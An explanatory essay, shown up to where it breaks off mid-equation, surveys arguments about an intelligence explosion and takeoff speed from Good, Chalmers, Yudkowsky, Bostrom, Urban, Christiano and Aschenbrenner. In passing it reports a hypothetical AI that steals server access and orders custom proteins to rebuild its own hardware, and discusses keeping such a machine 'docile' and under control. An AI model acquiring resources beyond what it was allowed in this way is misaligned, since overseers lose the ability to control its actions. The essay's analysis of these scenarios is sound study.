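# How quickly superhuman AI could become far more capable, and whether its thinking could be predicted

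## What is claimed, and the terms needed to discuss it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI development so much that years of progress happen within months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it in roughly this way. The idea dates back to the mid-twentieth century and is based on the observation that designing AI takes intelligence, so a machine that does it better than people could design an even better one.

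Most people encounter two claims together. The growth claim is that an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI could soon become vastly better than humans at almost everything. The prediction claim is that people could not foresee how such a system would think. The blogger Tim Urban (2015) brought both to a wide audience in *The AI Revolution*. In one of his scenarios, which Kottke (2015) quoted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a machine goes from the understanding of a four-year-old to 170,000 times human intelligence in two and a half hours. Urban wrote that people could then understand the result no better than a bumblebee understands Keynesian economics.

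Either claim could hold without the other. Suppose rapid AI progress ended in whole brain emulation, a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined such an emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed, able to read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints the passage). It would be far ahead of ordinary people, yet a close friend of the original person would have a fair idea of what it wants and how it argues, at least at first. After a few centuries of private thought, the friend's guesses might be worth little. In chess, progress was gradual, but the programs' moves are still hard to predict. Programs needed decades of human programming and ever faster chips to overtake the best players, with no explosion in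 ability at any point. Yet a grandmaster cannot reliably predict a strong program's next move, since anyone who always could would play as well as the program.

The grandmaster can still say with great confidence who will win. Researchers use the term Vingean uncertainty, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, for cases where an observer can predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions but not the exact actions. Urban makes a much stronger claim about prediction. In the extract that *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) reproduces, he says people could not comprehend what the machine does even if it tried to explain. A more practical question is whether people can read the reasoning of an existing system by looking at what it writes or at what goes on inside it.

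### Superintelligence and its three forms

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The study notes *Superintelligence Reading Group* give his definition as any intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program, however strong, because it excels in only one domain. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had already excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields (for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community).

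A slightly superhuman system is only somewhat better than the best human experts at the work in question, which in this debate is mostly AI research. Urban uses a similar phrase, "slightly superintelligent", for a machine as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. A reader who confuses the two will find the growth claim easier to believe than it should be, because Urban's machine has already undergone most of the growth.

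Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. The reference entry *Speed superintelligence* summarises one of them as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would look very slow to it. At ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform every existing system across many general domains. Current firms and universities are among those systems, so none of them qualifies. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 5*, this form does best on work that can be split into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

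A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (*Quality superintelligence*). It could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people do work that no other animal can. Vinge drew part of this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), two decades before Bostrom. He called merely fast thinking "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and that the strong kind mattered more.

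The forms differ in how much they gain from being scaled up. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one person would, unless they discover a clever way to divide the work. Groups also lose time to communication. Nobody knows what multiplying quality by ten would mean. "Slightly" and "vastly" therefore have fairly clear meanings for speed and numbers, but much vaguer ones for quality. Urban's figure of 170,000 times human intelligence does not correspond to anything one could measure.

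The same system can easily be slightly superhuman in one form and vastly superhuman in another. For example, an AI that does research slightly better than the best living scientist and runs in a million copies would be barely superhuman in quality, but it would outnumber any research staff a company has ever employed. Bostrom argued that each form could eventually build the other two. If he was right, a vast lead in numbers could become a vast lead in quality, though his argument doesn't establish how long that would take.

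### How developers make and run present systems

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models. A language model is a type of program called a neural network. It turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of simple calculations, and turns the result back into text. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers in the network, called weights. Training is the process that sets these weights.

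The weights start out random. The network receives a stretch of text from its training data and guesses the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. A training algorithm measures how far off the guess was, calculates which direction to move each weight to improve it, and shifts all the weights slightly. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the data doesn't have to come from people. In mathematics and programming, as Chan and colleagues describe, models generate their own attempts at problems and learn from whether those attempts succeed.

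All of this uses compute, the hardware and processing time that developers need to train AI systems, run them and test ideas on them. One training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Running the finished model takes additional compute. The model's weights are by then stored in a file, and anyone with that file can run as many copies as their hardware supports, each as skilled as the original, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train and cannot be copied.

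Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers' work AI models could do on one company's hardware. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI's hardware could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. This estimate of hardware capacity assumes that the models match expert researchers, that they need no more computing power than present ones, and that none of the hardware is used to serve customers. Even so, the low end of the range is far above the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

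Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, in more or less ordinary language, before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The model generates it one token at a time, as it does the answer, so the text is not a direct record of the network's computation. Because each new token depends on the ones before it, the model can use the text to work through problems that need many steps. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer, and it can be low even when the text is clear.

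No one at an AI company writes this reasoning or the computation beneath it by hand. Early AI researchers tried to write machine reasoning as explicit rules, which worked wherever people could state the rules but went badly for everything people do well without knowing how. A Knowledge at Wharton report on a talk by Urban includes the example of a letter B in a fancy font with a line through it, which a second grader can read easily. A programmer could never finish listing every shape that counts as a B. In training, the programmer instead supplies examples, a measure of error and a procedure for reducing the error, and the resulting weights contain a method of recognising letters that no person wrote.

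A model's makers can print out every one of its weights without learning what method it uses. They choose the data, the size of the network and what training rewards, then test the model to find out what it can do. Ordinary engineering therefore already supports part of the claim about prediction, even without considering superintelligence. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its internal activity.

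AI improves through hardware and software. Hardware progress means better chips and more of them. Software progress, as Chan and colleagues broadly define it, includes better data, algorithms and code, as well as better ways of running a laboratory. A company can use an improved model to help develop its successor almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. Recent writing on the growth claim therefore concentrates on software.

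Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Chan and colleagues rely on an estimate that software alone doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that pace, a developer could repeat this year's training result next year with roughly a sixth of the compute. Training more efficiently allows a more capable model on the same hardware (an increase in quality, in Bostrom's terms), while running a model more efficiently allows more copies of it (an increase in numbers). Chan and colleagues acknowledge that how to weigh one against the other is still unclear.

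### Words for fast growth

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The term covers a single program rewriting its own code, but also a laboratory where thousands of copies of a model work alongside people on the next model. The generation time is how long one cycle takes, from an improved AI to the better successor it helps build.

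Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call it fast or slow (sometimes hard or soft) depending on how long it lasts. A thirty-year takeoff could involve recursive self-improvement throughout without amounting to an intelligence explosion.

Economists who model takeoff care most about how quickly improvements become harder to find. They measure this by the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the effort that has ever gone into the field makes software four times as efficient. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human researchers or hardware. Chan and colleagues treat it as a precondition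 for an explosion driven by software alone.

The word "singularity" has two senses. In the mathematical sense, it is the finite date at which some growth equations reach infinity. No real process can do that, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The equation must therefore stop describing reality before that date. Vinge used the word more loosely for a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is closer to the prediction claim than to any growth curve.

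### From Good's paper to the laboratories

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and to 1959 work by the statistician I. J. Good. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century.

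Vinge presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as an argument with numbered premises in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published in 2014. The first part of Urban's essay appeared on 22 January 2015 and, according to the forum post *the ai revolution link*, had been shared 22,000 times on social media by the time the second part came out.

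The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed it. Their signatures do not commit their employers, and Chan and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Still, people inside the companies trying to automate AI research now treat an intelligence explosion as a possible result of their own work, possibly within a few years, whereas earlier writers had mostly discussed machines that someone else might build.

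## The case that a small lead over humans would grow quickly

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

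Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that a machine better than people at designing machines could build one more intelligent than itself. Suppose people can build machines up to some level of intelligence and no higher. Any machine they build is at or below that level. If the machine is a better designer than they are, it can build another machine above that level, and so more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

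Good's argument supports a sequence of increasingly capable machines, but not necessarily an explosion, because each machine might be only slightly better than the last. Good also compared his machine with any one person, while thousands of people design today's chips and AI systems. A machine could therefore outperform every individual engineer and still contribute less than the whole field. Finally, Good assumed a machine that *far* surpasses people from the outset. The claim that a small lead would grow quickly also has to explain how a machine would get that far ahead.

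Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote him, and Chalmers and Yudkowsky both stop just before it. The condition affects whether people would benefit from the explosion, not how fast it would go. Good thought the benefit was urgent, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes how developers now build AI. He declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

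### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument that an opponent could attack one premise at a time. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

1. People will build AI before long.
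2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", an important condition that I. J. Good's version lacks. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but chose decades to be cautious.

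He had two main reasons for expecting AI at all. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce similar intelligence much faster. Even so, he said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to improve the method so that it produces geniuses. Brain emulation is also doubtful, because past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm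 or extend the training. Developers build today's leading systems this way, so the premise looks stronger now than it did when Chalmers had to leave the method open.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Chalmers supported it with an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best they can design. The first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its human designers (δ is 1.1 in this example). The *n*th machine in the line is then at least δⁿ times as intelligent as those designers, so if δ is above 1, the machines' intelligence eventually passes any given level.

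The thesis only has to hold long enough to reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, gains of 10% per generation would have to continue for 49 generations. The thesis also only has to hold for one kind of system, provided its members can keep producing better members of the same kind.

It could still fail well before that. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this sort. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a total improvement of only about 21%, however many generations there are. Each machine can therefore improve on its maker, as Good argued, without producing an intelligence explosion.

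Chalmers replied that small differences between people already make large differences to what they design. Turing, for example, came up with the computer, while an average person would have come up with nothing important. This is suggestive, but it's one case, and Turing was working in a field where almost everything was still undiscovered. It doesn't show whether a slightly better Turing, arriving after the first had made the easy discoveries, would have made an equally large advance. Hanson and the philosopher David Thorstad have made similar objections much more forcefully.

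The same machines can satisfy the thesis on one scale of intelligence and violate it on another, because a logarithmic scale turns repeated 10% gains into equal small steps. Chalmers restricted his argument to scales that roughly match ordinary judgements of intelligence, which leaves "10% more intelligent" meaningful but not very precise.

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restated the argument without that assumption. His version needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, because better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. It also needs other capacities that people care about to rise along with that one. This second step takes the argument from "better at designing AI" to "better at almost everything", and Chalmers treated it as an open question for each capacity. He found it more plausible for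 doing science than for being happy. The link could also be indirect, since a system with no gift for diplomacy might be very good at building systems that have one. Chalmers thought indirect links more likely.

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Wars, energy shortages and laws could all do this. An AI+ might also choose not to create a more intelligent successor, either because it worked out that doing so was against its own interests or because its designers had made it reluctant. Chalmers thought that motivational obstacles, in humans or machines, were the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen. He was less sure that anyone could keep up a ban. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the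 US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

Chalmers acknowledged that a resource shortage could count either as a defeater or as evidence that the system never had the capacity to build a successor. The choice matters because, if a lack of computing hardware is a defeater, his conclusion could be true even in a world where hardware runs short and superintelligence never appears.

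### How long each generation takes

If the proportionality thesis holds, nothing interferes, and each generation is 10% better than the last, then after 25 generations the system is about eleven times as good as it was at the start (1.1²⁵ is 10.8). At one generation per year, this takes 25 years, which leaves time for a political response. At one generation per month, it takes about two years. The premises are consistent with both timescales because they specify only how much each generation improves, so the claim that growth would be quick needs a separate argument.

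*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described how the same gain per generation can produce very different speeds in a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and these can split more atoms. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. At that rate, the pile's output doubled about every 1,155 generations, which took two minutes. This was slow enough for Fermi to watch the instruments and shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

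Fermi's reaction grew slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006 per generation, the gain per generation would have been the same, but the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, leaving Fermi no time to react.

Yudkowsky said he wanted to introduce a quantity he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, not to argue by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. If each round yields less than the one before, improvement fizzles out. If the returns are just high enough to sustain improvement, AI speeds up the world economy gradually. Yudkowsky reserved "intelligence explosion" for returns that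 are well above that threshold and arrive quickly.

Yudkowsky had two reasons for expecting high returns. The first is that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder for evolution to find. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. His second reason is stronger. People have invented farming, science and computers with much the same brain, and have never been able to use those advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its advances to improve its own mind, so human history may be a poor guide to how fast it could progress. That removes one reason for expecting slow growth, but it doesn't show that improvements to an artificial mind would be easy to find, and Yudkowsky presented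 the size of the returns as an open problem.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could make some improvements quickly because they don't require anyone to build anything. In his fast scenario, the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals the use of many more servers, so it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict protein structures, order custom proteins from laboratories by email, and use them to construct much better hardware. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures without being generally intelligent, which suggests some caution about the milestones in such scenarios. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI that runs short of one resource may well look for a substitute, whereas Fermi's nuclear pile had no way to work around a control rod. This difference favours faster growth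 in AI.

AI could also speed up through a simpler process, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Chalmers called it a speed explosion and distinguished it from an intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other. Suppose that human-level machines take over the design of computer chips, and that each doubling of chip speed takes two years of work as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky used the same series in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete.

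The series can't go on forever, since the twenty-fifth doubling would take less than four seconds, which is too short to manufacture a chip. But Chalmers expected AI+ to run on hardware much faster than the brain, so he thought the steps after AI+ would be quicker than the step that led to it. He added that a modest gain in intelligence with a very large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion, even if returns to intelligence itself diminished.

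### Copying, editing and Bostrom's formula

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives a more concrete account of why machines might improve faster than people do. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres per second, while optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. These differences leave room for a large speed-up on tasks that have to be done step by step, though a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once.

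Copying has advantages besides adding workers. A billion copies of a program could pool their data every hour, so each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Copies that share a goal would also avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations.

Software is also much easier to experiment on than a biological brain. With an emulated brain, researchers could add neurons to one region, or make them more excitable, and see what happened. Genetic enhancement of people is slower to test because the children have to grow up first, and Bostrom thought this lag alone counted strongly against a fast takeoff by that route.

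Most of what a present-day language model can do depends on its weights, so "editing its own code" is a slightly misleading description of how it would improve itself. A model can edit the ordinary software around it in minutes, but substantially changing its weights usually requires more training, which can take months. A model trying to improve itself would be doing roughly what its developers already do, but with many more workers.

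Bostrom summarised the question of speed in a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. At first, most of the effort comes from people. Later the system may reach what Bostrom called the crossover, after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work.

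If a system past the crossover has design effort proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence first doubles in one year, the speed of later doublings depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays level, the system improves twice as fast each time its intelligence doubles, so every later doubling also takes a year and the system is eight times as intelligent after three years. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the second doubling takes six months and the third takes three, so the system is eight times as intelligent after 21 months. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty. The system then gains the same amount of intelligence every year, so its doublings take one, two and four years, and it takes seven years to become eight times as intelligent.

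So a sceptic has to show that improvements get harder to find at least as quickly as the effort grows. Otherwise, progress still speeds up in absolute terms. A believer also needs more evidence than the feedback loop, which is present in all three cases.

Bostrom called the formula "merely qualitative" because nobody had said how to measure its terms. He also saw no general rule for how recalcitrance changes. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last few pieces are easy again. Economists have since replaced the formula with growth equations whose terms they can at least try to estimate.

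Bostrom expected AI to be easy to improve around human level (low "recalcitrance"), and later developments have weakened this part of his case the most. One of his reasons was that an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people have written. Another was that a project could buy far more hardware once its system worked. In a comment on the reading-group page *Superintelligence 6*, a participant objected that developers would probably have used up both of these on the way to human level. Language models now train on written material from the start, so that source of improvement has largely been used up, and developers have already spent heavily on hardware. Both can still contribute something, but they no longer look like large untapped gains for the first human-level machine.

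The same page illustrates how far away the crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves Google 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only slightly sooner. A company can therefore use its own product every day and still be far from an explosion. Improving an AI that did most of the work of AI research would bring the next improvement much sooner, so the speed of growth depends heavily on what share of the work the AI does.

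Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one was possible. He admitted that a transition this quick has no precedent "outside myth and religion".

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments is about distance and doesn't depend on feedback. He drew a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. People tend to imagine a shorter scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Bostrom's book has a similar figure titled "A less anthropomorphic scale?".

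If that picture is right, an AI that improved at a steady rate would look stupid for a long time and then pass through the entire human range quite suddenly. It would be only slightly superhuman for a short time. But this conclusion depends on how far apart the two people are placed. Their brains are very similar, which is a reason to place them close together, but their contributions to physics are so different that someone who measured intelligence by results would place them far apart. In practice, the width of the human range has to be measured task by task.

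Urban combined this scale with the feedback loop. In the passage Kottke quoted, a system at the level of the village idiot aims to improve its own intelligence. Once it reaches Einstein's level, the work is easier and it can make bigger leaps, which take it far beyond any human. The leaps keep getting larger and more frequent.

Urban's story fairly represents the loop that Good described, and it explains better than most academic versions why the loop might matter. But its leaps get both larger and more frequent, which Bostrom's formula gives when recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance stays level, each doubling takes as long as the last, and if it rises steeply, the leaps get further apart. Urban vividly describes the first case, but a reader could easily take it for the only one.

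It is also odd to start the process at the level of a village idiot, who can't design AI systems. There is no obvious reason why a machine with the same general ability could. Good's argument applies only once the machine is better at design than the people who built it. Chalmers allowed that a system well below human level might have a special ability to improve itself, but he thought human beings were the clearest case of something able to start the process. Muehlhauser (2015) made a similar correction in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. He expected progress to come mostly from human engineering before human-level AI, and mostly from self-improvement after it.

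Urban's essay *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* opens with a different argument, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that human progress as a whole keeps accelerating. To illustrate it, Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him. He says the man would have to go back to about 12,000 BC to find someone whom 1750 would shock as badly. The argument from self-improvement doesn't depend on this view. Bostrom deliberately avoided basing his case on historical growth curves, and Muehlhauser warned that Urban's claim about recent acceleration was heavily disputed.

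Urban mostly drops Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters". He assumes away one possible defeater by giving his machine the goal of improving itself, but his account of the leaps leaves out hardware shortages and human interference. He also shortens the timescale. Chalmers stipulated decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, while Urban's machine makes its final leap, to 170,000 times human intelligence, in 90 minutes. Muehlhauser, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute and agreed with most of Urban's essay, pointed out that only a minority of experts expected such a rapid transition.

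He also pointed out that a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that some learning has to wait for a slow natural process to finish. To a machine on this schedule, he wrote, even a one-second experiment is slow. Going from human level to 170,000 times human level in steps of 10% takes about 126 generations. If they all fit into 90 minutes, each machine has roughly 43 seconds to design, build and test its successor.

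## The case for a gradual but fast acceleration through automated research

Many researchers who expect AI progress to speed up enormously think AI will take over AI research piece by piece, at several companies, while people do the rest. They expect progress to quicken as AI's share of the work grows, whereas in Urban's story one machine leaves everyone else behind in an afternoon. By the time any system is slightly better than the best human researchers, weaker systems would already have been speeding up the work for some time.

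### Mediocre self-improvers before excellent ones

Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Takeoff speeds*. Building a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than building the thing itself. If many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. The blogger niplav summarizes the implication for recursive self-improvement as AIs that are bad at improving themselves coming first, then passable ones, and only then very good ones.

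Suppose this year's best model saves a laboratory 5% of its research time, next year's saves 20%, and the one after that saves half. By the time the third model arrived, the laboratory and its competitors would have had two years of practice with weaker ones. A single project could still pull ahead, but its rivals would also have AI that was good at research.

A related argument starts from what Bostrom called the crossover, the moment when AI overtakes people as the main source of progress. The two contribute equally at that point, so progress is only about twice as fast as people could manage alone. If AI could already improve itself ten times as fast as people could improve it, the crossover would have come earlier. This holds only if AI's contribution rises smoothly. If one new model raised it from almost nothing to ten times the human contribution, progress would skip the stage where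 the two are equal.

Believers in such jumps often cite human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours, yet only humans developed technology, so a small change in design seems to have made a huge difference. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. Their lack of it is therefore weak evidence of what a similar brain could do if it had been selected for that ability all along. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are less likely to miss a large, easy improvement. The reply is weaker for abilities that nobody has thought to train or test.

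It is also weaker where a half-finished idea is worth nothing. Some algorithms turn an impractical calculation into a routine one, with no useful version in between. Christiano doesn't rule out something similar in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post summarising the dispute, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

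Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% recently. The whole transition might last only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Christiano says the disagreement is mainly about the time before superintelligence. He expects weaker AI to have already changed the world by then, so a slower takeoff means AI matters sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous" in a 2021 comment on the essay.

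### A decade of progress in a year

Even if AI takes over research work at a steady rate, progress can speed up very unevenly. Suppose a project needs 100 days of human work and AI does its share in almost no time. The project takes 50 days if AI does half the work, 30 days if it does 70%, ten days if it does 90%, and one day if it does 99%. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. People could therefore see modest gains for years and enormous ones soon after.

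The researcher Tom Davidson built a more detailed model with the same pattern. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes it, early systems such as OpenAI's code-writing Codex speed up AI progress a little. Near-human systems later do most of the research, so the later stages take much less time than one would expect from the early ones.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a much bolder forecast in 2024 in "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He put the trend in algorithmic efficiency at slightly more than threefold a year. (Chan and colleagues use an estimate of about sixfold.) He argued that automated researchers could probably fit ten years of progress at his rate, a 100,000-fold improvement, into one year. He compared the resulting jump in ability to the one between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, or between a preschooler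 and a clever high-school student, except that it would start from systems as good as expert AI researchers.

The forecast depends on a very large workforce. Aschenbrenner expected the hardware of 2027 to support perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. Chan and colleagues use half a million tokens per working day, or about 1,000 a minute, and by that measure his estimate may be ten times too high. His conclusion allows for such an error, because he assumed that progress would become only ten times faster even though the workforce would grow roughly a millionfold from the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory when he wrote.

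Aschenbrenner expected only a tenfold gain from a millionfold larger staff because researchers need compute for their experiments, and the supply of compute would not grow a millionfold too. The tenfold gain would have to come from using the same hardware better. Automated researchers could check every line of code before a run, choose only the most informative experiments, and learn to predict large results from small tests. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding silly bugs and uninformative experiments would by itself cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

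Aschenbrenner found one objection, from his friend James Bradbury, the most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress at the frontier. If extra researchers made such a difference, the academics should be contributing more. Bradbury thinks they aren't because they don't have enough compute. Aschenbrenner answered that most of them had been working on other problems and don't know the details of how companies train their best models. That may well be true, but the academics also lack compute, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explanations matters more.

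Aschenbrenner expected research to speed up gradually. In his sketch, AI engineers with blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027. Systems that automate more than 90% of the work then make it at least three times as fast in 2027 or 2028, and it reaches the tenfold pace a year later. The threefold figure is well below the tenfold speedup from 90% automation in the 100-day project example. He allowed for remaining human bottlenecks and the difficulty of coordinating a huge automated organisation.

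### The loop as an equation

A large workforce would produce a burst of progress, but the workforce has to keep growing for progress to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues describe how it could grow with no new hardware. Better AI enlarges the effective research workforce because the systems do more of the work, do it faster and need less compute. That larger workforce then builds better AI, and the cycle repeats. They write that at full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

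Better computer chips also help engineers design the next generation of chips, but, like Google's faster search engine, they speed up only a small part of the work.

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation in 1995 for how research produces new technology, and recent models of AI progress start from it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the adaptation. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

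New efficiency per year = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ accounts for crowding, which occurs because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff multiplies output by only 1.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage rate at which the same staff can improve efficiency falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles.

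With a fixed human staff, percentage growth keeps falling. The staff must grow to hold it steady. Each doubling of the staff can sustain λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research effort, or *r*. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, *r* is 1.5.

Now let AI supply all the labour. If *C* is the compute available for running automated researchers, doubling either the compute or the efficiency doubles the number of researchers. So L = C·A, and substituting this into the equation gives

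New efficiency per year = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

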